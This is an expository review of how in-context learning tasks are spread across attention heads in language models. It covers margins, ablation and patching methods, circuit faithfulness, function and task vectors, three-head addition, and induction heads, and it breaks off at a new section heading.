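# In-Context Tasks Spread over Many Attention Heads, and Whether a Small Circuit Can Predict the Behaviour

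## Background: attention heads, circuits and what it means for a task to be spread out

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task that examples in its prompt specify, without any change to its weights, the numbers that training has set. The prompt can be very short:

```
The heating failed twice -> bar
We laughed all the way home -> foo
My steak arrived burnt -> bar
The view took my breath away -> foo
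The clerk ignored us for an hour ->
```

A capable model continues the unlabelled last line, called the query, with "bar". Nothing in its training text tied "bar" to bad experiences, so the model has to get the connection from the four labelled lines, which it does in a single pass over the prompt. Gao and Gao (2026) ran most of the experiments in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* on prompts of this form.

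Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts, have looked for the components that perform in-context tasks. An early answer was that a few attention heads are mostly responsible. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) summed the average outputs of a small set of heads and found that the resulting vector could make the model perform the task on a prompt with no examples. Later work found tasks to which dozens or hundreds of heads each contribute a little, including some that push the model away from the correct answer. People call such tasks "spread out" or "distributed", but these terms cover several different situations, and a single experiment can give the same result in two of them.

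### From heads to a margin

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer has several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. At each position, an attention head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds a transformed version of that average to the current position's residual stream.

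Textbooks usually stack the outputs of a layer's heads and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this equals giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the results. The heads of one layer therefore run independently and meet only in the sum. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the residual stream at the last token after layer ℓ is

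h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + Σⱼ a(ℓ, j)

where m(ℓ) is the output of the layer's MLP and a(ℓ, j) the output of its j-th head. Follow this back to the first layer and the final vector turns out to be the token's starting vector, e, plus every head output plus every MLP output. Qwen3-4B, one of the models in Gao and Gao's study, has 36 layers of 32 heads, so 1,152 of the terms in that sum are heads.

To choose the next token, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix that gives one score, a logit, to each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns logits into probabilities. The margin is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the alternative. When both labels are single tokens the softmax's normalising term cancels, the margin is just the difference between two logits, and the sum carries straight through:

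margin = (w·e + Σᵢ w·aᵢ + Σₗ w·mₗ) / ρ

Here w is the direction in the residual stream that separates the correct label from the alternative, and ρ is the root-mean-square size of the final vector. The logarithm is natural, so the margin is in nats. A margin of 1.2 nats means odds of about 3.3 to 1 in favour of the correct label, and 2 nats means about 7 to 1. The equation is an identity, but it is useful for checking the calculation. When Gao and Gao computed the right-hand side from recorded outputs in Qwen3-4B, it matched the model's margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats.

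Each term in the sum is a component's direct contribution. These contributions always add up to the total, but they attribute each effect to the last component that wrote it. A head that only affects where later heads attend has a direct contribution near zero, but may still be indispensable. The divisor ρ also depends on every component, so removing a large one slightly rescales the contributions of all the others.

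The main reason to use the margin rather than accuracy or probability, according to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, is that a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference but not to a probability. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have contributed. Accuracy is worse still, because all the credit can go to the one component that happens to tip the model into answering correctly. The margin's weakness is that it also rises when the wrong answer gets less likely, so on a prompt that the model gets wrong, general damage to the network can look like an improvement.

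### Ablation and activation patching

Experimenters test whether a component matters by ablating it. They overwrite its output, run the model again and measure how much the margin changes. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over some reference prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt.

The choice of ablation method matters. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, objected that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on a head's usual output as a constant offset. Zero ablation also gave them noisy results. Mean and resample ablation are gentler because they delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. For example, suppose one head signals "a short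 label comes next" after every arrow, and another head's output depends on whether the query describes something unpleasant. Mean ablation over prompts like the one above would preserve the first head's signal but remove the second's information about the query. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how networks compensate for damage, notes that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many different insertions. The two methods give different results wherever later layers respond nonlinearly.

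*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all of these methods on one scale. For a pair of prompts with opposite answers, a component's normal value is +1, its value on the partner prompt is −1, and the midpoint is 0. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 2, so an activation of zero is −2 on the scale. Setting this neuron to zero makes it signal "false" twice as strongly as it does on the real false statement, rather than only removing its information about truth. If the two activations had been 1 and −1, zero ablation would have removed exactly that information. So effect sizes from different ablation methods, or from the same method on different components, may not be comparable.

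Activation patching is more targeted. The experimenter picks two prompts that differ in one respect, say the prompt above and a copy whose query is "The clerk gave us free cake". The experimenter runs the model on the copy and saves its activations, then runs it on the original with one activation replaced by the saved one. If the margin for "bar" is +1.2 nats on the original and −1.2 on the copy, and patching one head lowers +1.2 to +0.9, that head accounts for 0.3 of the 2.4-nat difference, or one eighth. A component that responds the same way to both queries will look inert, because patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the prompts.

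The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean one (noising) shows which ones the behaviour needs, and copying from clean into corrupted (denoising) shows which are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Even a component that passes several such tests may not hold what its name suggests. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied a head in a Qwen model that helps with clock arithmetic. Restoring the head's normal activation after ablation repaired 82% of the damage. But moving that activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21 nats, while a control that carried over no change of operation raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying something broader than "add".

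### Circuits and the three tests

Wang and colleagues treat a model as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They studied indirect object identification, such as predicting that "Anna" comes next in "When Anna and Tom left, Tom handed the keys to". In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, they identified 26 heads that account for most of this behaviour.

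To run a circuit on its own, they replace every head outside it with that head's mean. They took the means over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the task's own sentences would have preserved the clue that one name occurs twice. Running a named set alone in this way is a keep-only test, and its outcome can depend heavily on what stands in for the rest of the model. Write F for the average margin, M for the whole model and C for the circuit. Their three criteria are then:

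- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The model's margin was 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so it kept 87%.
- Completeness: for every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. The circuit has to resemble the model when both suffer the same damage as well as when both are intact.
- Minimality: for every node v in the circuit there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a large difference.

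Completeness is the most demanding criterion. If a model has two identical pathways, either of which can give the answer, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if that pathway is removed from both the circuit and the model, the model can still give the answer and the circuit can't, which shows that the circuit was incomplete. There are too many subsets of 26 heads to check them all, so Wang and colleagues searched greedily for subsets whose removal produced a large gap between the circuit and the model. They found gaps of up to 3.09 nats, almost as large as the model's original margin. The circuit did better on minimality, although the standard was low, since each head only had to change the margin by at least 1% of its original value in some version of the circuit with other heads removed.

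### Kinds of spread

Let D(S) be the drop in margin when the heads in set S are ablated together, and D(i) the drop when only head i is ablated. A behaviour is concentrated if one or very few heads account for nearly all of the margin and every other D(i) is close to zero. It is additive if many heads have small drops and D(S) equals the sum of the D(i) for any set S of those heads. It is redundant if D(S) exceeds that sum; in the extreme case, ablating any one head has no effect, but ablating them all removes the whole margin. It is opposing if some drops are positive and others negative, so that removing some heads increases the margin. It is conditional if D(i) depends on the prompt, so that the heads that matter for one prompt have no effect on another. These labels can overlap, and a set of heads may be both additive and opposing.

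Five toy models show how they differ. Each has a margin of exactly 1.2 nats, and ablating a head simply deletes its contribution.

| Toy model | Change when one head goes | Change when several go |
|---|---|---|
| One head of 1.2 | −1.2 | nothing further to find |
| Twelve heads of 0.1 | −0.1 each | any six: −0.6; all twelve: −1.2 |
| Two heads, either of which suffices | 0 each | both: −1.2 |
| Thirty heads of +0.1 against eighteen of −0.1 | −0.1 or +0.1 | the thirty: −3.0; the eighteen: +1.8; all 48: −1.2 |
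| Two teams of six heads, 0.2 per head, each team active on half the prompts | −0.1 each on average; −0.2 or 0 on a given prompt | one team: −0.6 on average; −1.2 or 0 on a given prompt |

Under the one-head model, ablating heads one at a time is enough to find the head responsible for a task. Some real cases come close to this. Quirke found that one head dominated arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although in a Llama model of similar size, questions about digits depended on a group of five heads.

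In the twelve-head model, the same procedure is still correct, but its results are easy to misread. If measurement noise is around 0.15 nats, a head-by-head screen will detect no effect, and a careless reader could conclude that attention heads do not matter for the task. Ablating the heads jointly corrects this error. It also tests additivity, because if the effects are additive, the drop for any group should equal the sum of its members' individual drops.

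If two heads can each do the whole task, ablating either one alone has no effect, so single-head ablation misses both even with perfect measurement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fully dormant backup head can be identical to an irrelevant head on every score computed one component at a time in the intact model. In GPT-2 small, for example, ablating the three main heads that copy the correct name reduced a 2.57-nat margin by only 0.28 nats, because eight backup heads made up most of the loss. Ablating all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring how much a head's ablation effect grows once the main heads are ablated. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their ranking scored 0.94 at recovering the eight known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best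 score from the intact model.

Patching gives a different result for the two-head model. When both heads are corrupted, restoring either one recovers the full 1.2 nats. The two separate restorations therefore add up to 2.4 nats, twice the margin to be explained. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this mismatch between patching and ablation in an idealised model, where different quantities determine whether patching a component is sufficient and whether ablating it does harm.

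*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the inputs to a component into AND gates (all inputs necessary), OR gates (any one enough) and ADDER gates (contributions sum). Noising recovers every input to the AND and ADDER gates but not to the OR gates, while denoising recovers every input to the OR and ADDER gates but not to the AND gates. By running both, researchers can distinguish redundant connections from additive ones. Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, which is a reason to expect published circuits to be missing some backup components.

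Cancellation between supporting and opposing heads also hides the structure of the thirty-against-eighteen model. Ablating all 48 heads lowers the margin by 1.2 nats, the same drop as ablating the single head in the first model or all twelve in the second, so the 3.0 nats of support and 1.8 of opposition can't be inferred from it. A keep-only test can also mislead. Keeping twelve of the supporting heads and removing the other 36 gives a margin of exactly 1.2, which is a perfect faithfulness score for a circuit that leaves out three quarters of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem for judging circuits. It also arises in practice. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave the small model Pythia-410M examples of number pairs labelled by a hidden rule. Removing eight supporting heads changed the margin by −0.25 nats, removing six opposing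 heads changed it by +0.29, and removing all fourteen left it unchanged.

Opposition between heads can also look like redundancy. Suppose one head writes +2.0 and a second writes −0.4 times whatever the first wrote, for a margin of 1.2. Ablating the first head also reduces the second head's output to zero, so the margin drops by 1.2 rather than 2.0, as if a backup head had contributed 0.8. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what researchers have called self-repair is this kind of effect, in which a head that was already opposing another stops doing so when the other is removed.

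In the model with two teams of six, averages hide the fact that half of the heads are idle on any given prompt. Over a balanced set of prompts, every head's mean drop is 0.1 and either team's is 0.6, exactly as in the twelve-head model, so only the results for single prompts show the difference. Wang gives evidence of real conditional spread, having found that a group of heads suppressed the right answer on a number-rule task but supported it on an antonym task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives weaker evidence, because the circuit it tested hardly explained even the prompts it was found on. That circuit, found automatically on two-person sentences in GPT-2, had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those sentences, falling to −0.41 on a variant with filler and −0.62 on one with three people.

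### Counting contributors

It helps to have one number for how widely a behaviour is spread. If cᵢ is the contribution of head i, the effective number of contributors is

N = (Σ|cᵢ|)² / Σcᵢ²

The result is 1.44/1.44 = 1 for the one-head model, 1.44/0.12 = 12 for twelve heads of 0.1, and 4.8²/0.48 = 48 for thirty heads against eighteen. When contributions are unequal, the result falls between 1 and the number of heads, and larger contributions count for more. Statisticians and physicists call this the participation ratio. *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (2026) applies it to attention weights to estimate how many heads take part in retrieving a fact from a long text.

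N does not work when heads are redundant. In the model where either of two heads suffices, removing one head alone causes no drop, so N is 0/0. Using direct contributions does not fix this, because a backup head that is inactive until the other fails contributes nothing, so N is 1. Restoring heads by patching does give 2, but the contributions then add up to twice the margin. The problem is that N is calculated from one fixed number per head, while a redundant head's contribution depends on which other heads are present. Conditional spread causes a milder version of this problem. For the two teams of six, N is 12 on averaged contributions and 6 on any single prompt.

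Because the formula uses absolute values, small contributions count toward N even when they cancel. Suppose we add a thousand heads to the one-head model, each writing ±0.002 nats, half in each direction. The margin is still 1.2 and one head is still responsible for it, but N rises from 1 to about 7. Real models have many such small contributions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that thousands of components push down on any given token in any context, and that the negative push on a token that narrowly lost looks much like the push on one that was only a candidate. A large N therefore means little without comparing it with the N of an arbitrary token, or first discarding the heads whose effects are indistinguishable from noise.

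### Heads and dimensions

The number of heads that take part doesn't determine how many different directions they write in. The residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a single head typically works in 64 or 128 of them, so as Elhage and colleagues observe, two heads can easily write into separate subspaces and never interact. They can also write in the same direction. Twelve heads that each contribute 0.1 to the margin might all add a small multiple of one vector, or they might add twelve mutually perpendicular vectors, each with a small component along w. The margin is 1.2 and N is 12 in both cases, but a later head that reads a single direction could pick up the whole signal in the first case and only a fraction of it in the second.

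The participation ratio can also count dimensions if it is computed from the eigenvalues of the covariance of the heads' outputs instead of the heads' contributions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies the ratio to text embeddings and traces it to a 1970 paper by Bell and Dean. It notes that the ratio equals 1 when all variation lies along one line and d when variation is equal in d directions. A task can thus have a head count of twelve and a dimension count of one. Gao and Gao found a similar case in which about twenty heads in the middle layers record the class of each example sentence at the label that follows it, and for a given two-class task they all write along a single direction.

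Attention heads may not be the natural unit of analysis. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trained a set of simpler attention units to reproduce the attention layers of Pythia-160M, then counted how many of the original heads it took to supply 90% of each unit. One head was enough for about half of the units, two for a quarter, and three or more for the rest. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split the weight matrices into components and found none that sat entirely inside one head, though it notes that weights in several heads are only indirect evidence of a computation across them. Some of the spread that head-by-head experiments detect may therefore come from dividing the network into heads rather than into its natural units.

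A task that hundreds of heads carry out may still have a short description. If the heads' contributions add and point the same way, one direction and one total might be enough. This is harder when some heads oppose the others. In the thirty-against-eighteen model, a description that gets the supporting heads right to within 5% can be off by 0.15 nats, an eighth of the margin. It would still predict the right answer, as would a description that was off by a whole nat. Predicting that a model will answer "bar" is therefore a much weaker result than predicting that it will prefer "bar" by 1.2 nats on a new prompt. Can a short list of heads, or a direction and a magnitude, predict the size of the behaviour as well as its presence?

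## Task vectors and function vectors: a task summed from selected heads

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that on simple tasks one vector at one position can replace the examples in the prompt with little loss. A model could instead compare each query directly with every example, in which case there would be no single vector to find. Todd and colleagues, working at the same time, traced a similar task vector to a small set of attention heads. Most later attempts to count the heads behind a task start from their method.

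### One vector in place of the examples

Hendel and colleagues used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". To separate the task from the query, they replaced the query with a dummy word ("Plum"), ran the model, and copied the residual stream at the final arrow after layer L. This single vector is the task vector. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the arrow's residual stream at layer L with the task vector. The layers after L could use the query and the task vector, but not the examples.

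They tried this on 18 tasks, including translation, plurals and capital cities, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The vector preserved around 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples, while the models reached only 10–20% with neither examples nor vector. The best L, which they chose on separate prompts, was a middle layer in every model.

A model with examples in its prompt may work differently from one that has only the vector. To check, Hendel and colleagues left the examples for one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for another. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. With examples for the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. So the later layers mostly relied on the vector even though the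 examples were still available. The test provides less evidence about the earlier layers, because overwriting the arrow's residual stream also deletes whatever information those layers had added to it.

A task vector is the whole residual stream at one token, so it contains the output of every head and MLP up to layer L. The task passes through one position, but we can't infer from this whether a few heads or hundreds put it there.

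A model also doesn't have to build a strong task vector. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch to infer a linear function from examples. Copying a task vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing, but the models did better when given the examples. In deeper models, the information about the task seemed to spread across layers, and the vector became less distinct.

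### How to build a function vector

Todd and colleagues began with a cruder version of the same idea. They averaged the residual stream at layer 12 of GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, over many antonym prompts. Adding this average to a prompt that contained only a new word produced the word's antonym 24.3% of the time. They then looked for the heads that supplied the useful part of the average:

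1. For each task t, run the model on 100 prompts with ten correctly labelled examples each, and average every head's output at the last token. Call the average for the j-th head of layer ℓ ā(ℓ, j, t).
2. Shuffle the labels, so that "hot → cold, tall → short" might become "hot → short, tall → cold". The examples no longer show what the task is.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt s, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's effect is the rise in the probability of the correct answer y:

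   effect(ℓ, j) = P(y | s, with a(ℓ, j) set to ā(ℓ, j, t)) − P(y | s)

4. Average the effect over 25 shuffled prompts per task and over all tasks, and rank the heads by the result.
5. Take the set A of the k highest-ranked heads and sum their averages to get the function vector:

   v(t) = Σ ā(ℓ, j, t), over the heads in A

6. Add v(t) to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

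The ranking pools all tasks (18 for GPT-J), so every task uses the same heads and only the heads' average outputs differ. The selected heads mostly attend to the examples' labels. Three of GPT-J's top ten are also induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

Step 3 denoises one head at a time, so it can miss heads that help only in combination with others. It also measures probability rather than the margin, which has the drawback that Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out.

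Step 6 looks odd because some of the chosen heads are well above the layer where the vector enters. In GPT-J, the vector enters at layer 9, but the chosen heads include some in layers 12 and 24. Todd and colleagues therefore also tried adding each head's average output at its own layer. This did worse on English–French translation and better on past tenses, but typically reached the same peak accuracy.

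### What the vector recovers

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on six main tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English–French translation, past tenses and plurals. They applied the vectors to prompts with shuffled labels and to prompts with no examples (zero-shot prompts). For GPT-J and Llama 2 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, they also reported accuracy on 34 other tasks.

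| Model and tasks | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, six tasks | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, six tasks | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, six tasks | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-J, 34 further tasks | | 80.4% | | 46.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, 34 further tasks | | 93.0% | | 74.2% |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten examples. On this set the intact model scores 100% by construction, so the shortfall measures what the vector misses. On zero-shot prompts it misses 42.5% of the answers in GPT-J and 16.2% in Llama 2 70B, and on the further tasks 53.9% and 25.8%. (Including the queries that GPT-J got wrong with examples hardly changed its results.)

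The vector does much better on shuffled prompts, where it misses only 9.2% in GPT-J. Shuffled prompts still show the format and the kind of word the answer should be, so much of the zero-shot shortfall is probably due to the vector carrying this information incompletely. For a few tasks, including sentiment labelling and synonyms, adding the vector to a zero-shot prompt had little effect at any layer of GPT-J.

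Selecting heads helped. Adding the sum of ten heads brought GPT-J to 57.5% on zero-shot prompts, while adding the average of the entire residual stream brought it to only 9.5%. The full average also contains everything else the model had computed about ten-example prompts, which seems to interfere when added to a different prompt. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by overwriting the old state instead of adding to it.

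Accuracy counts a near miss as a failure, even when the vector has had a large effect. With the English–French vector, GPT-J translated "wolf" incorrectly, but the log-probability of "lou", the start of the correct "loup", rose by 6.3. A correct answer also doesn't show that the vector gave that answer as large a margin over the alternatives as the examples would have.

### A trigger for later layers

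Todd and colleagues give three reasons to reject the simplest explanation of a function vector, which is that it raises the probability of every word that could be an answer, such as all capital cities.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" builds new vectors that decode directly to almost the same distribution over words as the original function vectors. For antonyms, a new vector that matched the original's 100 most likely words reached 4.8% accuracy on zero-shot prompts, and one that matched the whole vocabulary reached 39.6%, compared with 48.2% for the original.

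Antonyms also rule out a fixed offset between word vectors. If adding v turned "big" into "small" and adding it again turned "small" back into "big", then 2v would be zero, and so would v.

Finally, the effect is strongest when the vector is inserted in the early and middle layers, and it falls close to zero about two thirds of the way through the network. A vector that acted directly on the output would work just as well near the end, so this vector's effect must depend on processing in later layers.

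The function-vector heads are thus only part of the mechanism. They indicate which task to perform, and other components retrieve the answer, such as Damascus for the capital of Syria. The function-vector heads' direct contributions to the margin can therefore be very small.

### How small is a small number of heads?

Todd and colleagues describe the heads behind a function vector as "a small number". As a share of all the heads in each model, the numbers are:

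| Model | Heads in the model | Heads in the vector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

Only the GPT-J count has much empirical basis. Accuracy on most tasks began to level off at around ten heads, although on some it kept rising. For the larger models, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* scaled the number by hand, roughly in proportion to the total number of heads. This is why the share stays at 2–3% across models, and why using 100 heads for Llama 2 70B's vectors doesn't show that its tasks need that many.

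Later work has selected quite different shares of heads. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 50 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which has as many heads as Llama 2 7B. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they selected 20 of 208 heads, nearly 10%. They too describe the number as an empirical choice.

The effects of individual heads are better evidence that tasks are spread over many heads. The strongest head in GPT-J raised the probability of the correct answer by only about 0.053 on average, compared with 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, so no single head comes close to restoring a task. The effect might shrink with size because larger models spread a task over more heads, but Llama 2 70B also does better on shuffled prompts to begin with, so its probability has less room to rise.

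### Choosing heads by how unusual their attention is

Ranking heads by their effects takes a lot of compute. For GPT-J, testing 448 heads on 18 tasks with 25 prompts per task requires about 200,000 patched runs. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, choose heads by a rule that doesn't use the correct answer.

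A head's mean field is the average attention from one type of token to another, and it gives a prediction of what the head will write. The head's deviation is the difference between this prediction and what it actually writes. Deviation arises when the head attends somewhere unusual, or when the tokens it attends to hold information picked up from this particular context.

Evidence links deviation to in-context learning. Adler and colleagues replaced every head with its mean field in three sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public training checkpoints. Early in training, this did not change the models' loss on real text. A gap in loss opened around the time induction appeared, and then widened. Few-shot prompts that required more information from the context also tended to produce larger deviations.

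When Adler and colleagues ranked heads by average deviation, known in-context heads were near the top, along with heads that track position or content. For a given task, the heads' average deviations work as function vectors. Selecting heads by average deviation gave transfer accuracy comparable to selecting them by causal effect, and took a single forward pass.

That is encouraging for the idea of a function vector, but it makes any particular list of heads less special. The two rules measure different things, so if both produce good vectors, either they pick largely the same heads or a good vector doesn't depend much on which heads go into it. We can't tell from transfer accuracy which of these is true.

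### Addition with three heads

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a task for which the choice of heads matters a great deal. Each prompt gives five pairs of numbers that all differ by the same amount k, followed by a new number. With k = 17, the pairs might include "5 → 22" and "31 → 48". The model has to infer k from the pairs because k can't be worked out from the new number alone, whereas a word like "France" suggests a capital city even without examples. Llama 3 8B Instruct was right 87% of the time.

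They gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a coefficient between 0 and 1, and optimised the coefficients together so that the weighted sum of the heads' average outputs made the model add k on zero-shot prompts. A penalty on the total of the coefficients pushed most of them towards zero. After optimisation, 33 heads had coefficients above 0.2 and the other 991 had coefficients below 0.01.

The unweighted sum of those 33 heads gave 85% accuracy, almost as high as with the examples. The top 33 heads by Todd and colleagues' ranking gave 31%, and the top ten gave 5%. Ranking heads one at a time can therefore miss a set that works well together, as expected if many heads have little effect alone.

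Hu and colleagues suspected that most of the 33 heads supplied only general information, such as that the answer should be a number. To test this, they replaced heads' k-specific averages with their averages over all values of k. When only three heads, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13, carried information about k, accuracy was 79%. It was 61% with two heads and 21% with one. Three heads were therefore enough to specify which number to add, but the result doesn't show that they perform the addition alone, because the other 30 still contributed their general averages.

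The information may be concentrated in fewer than three heads. When Hu and colleagues multiplied the output of the best head by six, that head alone gave 85%. The second-best gave 83% and the third 66% when each was multiplied by five. No other head got above 19% at any multiple. The best head therefore already contained nearly all the information about k but was too weak at its normal strength to determine the answer, so combining heads mostly adds strength.

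Each of the three heads represents k in only a six-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Four of the dimensions track the last digit with waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and the other two track the rough size of k. Together, such waves can identify a digit. For example, 17 is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so it must end in 7. Results for two other Llama models were consistent with this, and results for a Qwen model suggested the same.

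Removing the three heads' information about k from ordinary five-example prompts cut accuracy from 87% to 43%. Doing the same for random sets of three from the 33 heads left accuracy at 86% or higher in 95% of cases. The three heads clearly matter, but the model still got nearly half of the answers right without their information about k. It must have other ways of getting k from the examples to the answer, which a vector built from three heads leaves out.

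Ordinary addition, like in-context addition, can be concentrated in a few heads. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that, for ordinary sums in GPT-J, patching 20 of the model's 448 heads restored more than 80% of the effect of patching them all.

### Adding up the examples

A function vector can also be split by example instead of by head. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had conjectured that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea for function vectors in six Gemma and Llama models.

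They computed a separate function vector for each prompt instead of averaging over many prompts. To isolate the share of example i, they blocked the last token's attention to all the other examples and recorded the vector vᵢ that the heads then produced. Finally, they looked for weights that would rebuild the full vector v from these parts:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

A single set of weights had to fit a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B the rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones (1 means the same direction) and accounted for at least 87.5% of their variance. They also kept most of the real vectors' power to make the model perform the task without examples.

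A head's output is by definition a weighted average over the tokens it attends to, but the weights depend on the whole prompt. Removing one example could change how much attention all the others get, so a fixed set of weights might not have worked.

A control makes the fit a little less impressive. When Wang, Wang and colleagues used example vectors from the wrong prompts of the same task, the cosine similarity was still often 0.80–0.85. Much of the vector is evidently common to all prompts for a task, so the evidence that a particular prompt's example vectors add up is the improvement over this control. In a preliminary test with 20 examples, the rebuilt vectors had 82% to 112% of the effect of the real ones, but the share of variance explained fell as low as 69%.

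The examples do not count equally. For verbs like "let", whose past tense is also "let", an example fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". "Make → made" fits only the first. With five examples in Gemma 2 2B, two of them clear, the fitted weights were as follows:

| | Ambiguous | Clear | Ambiguous | Clear | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples processed separately | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
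| Examples can attend to earlier ones | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

When the model processed each example separately, the last one got the most weight, although it was ambiguous. Once examples could attend to earlier ones, the weight shifted to the two clear examples. The function-vector heads' attention shifted in the same way. In prompts with ten examples, the share of their attention on the clear ones rose from 32% to 61%.

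Letting examples attend to one another could improve the function vector by changing where the heads attend or by changing the information they collect there. Wang, Wang and colleagues switched each change on and off separately in 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task and prompt layout. Changing where the heads attend noticeably improved the function vector in 146 combinations, and changing the information did so in 56.

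Hu and colleagues found that when an early example in a prompt suggested the wrong k, the contributions of later examples often pointed in the opposite direction and partly cancelled the error. This seems to conflict with simple addition, but the two results can both be true. Wang, Wang and colleagues blocked only the last token's attention, so a later example's vector could still depend on earlier examples and include a correction for them. The parts may add up at the end even though the model didn't compute them independently.

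These results concern the direction of the function vector more than its strength. Todd and colleagues added their vectors without rescaling them, but Wang, Wang and colleagues tried a range of multipliers and layers and kept the combination with the highest accuracy. The multipliers went up to 30 for Gemma 2 9B and 27B. A vector that must be scaled up to work can still identify the task, but how strongly the model prefers the correct answer depends partly on the multiplier the experimenter chose.

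## Copying heads and function-vector heads: which ones few-shot accuracy depends on

Three of the ten heads in GPT-J's function vectors are also induction heads, which were the leading explanation of in-context learning before anyone had extracted a function vector. Researchers can test the two explanations against each other by ablating heads. If in-context learning depends mainly on induction heads, removing them should ruin few-shot accuracy, the share of queries that a model gets right after a few examples. Researchers have tried this several times, with conflicting results.

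### How an induction head works

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the attended token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on which words usually go together.

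The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later reaches "Mrs" again:

1. At "Okafor", a head in an earlier layer attends one token back and adds a record to the residual stream that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head compares the current token with these records. "Okafor" has the matching record, so the head attends there and raises the logit of "Okafor".

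A few-shot prompt has the same kind of repetition. Every example has an arrow followed by an answer, so at the last arrow an induction head tends to attend to the earlier answers. Function-vector heads mostly attend to those answers too, which makes the two kinds of head hard to separate.

### The 50th token and the 500th

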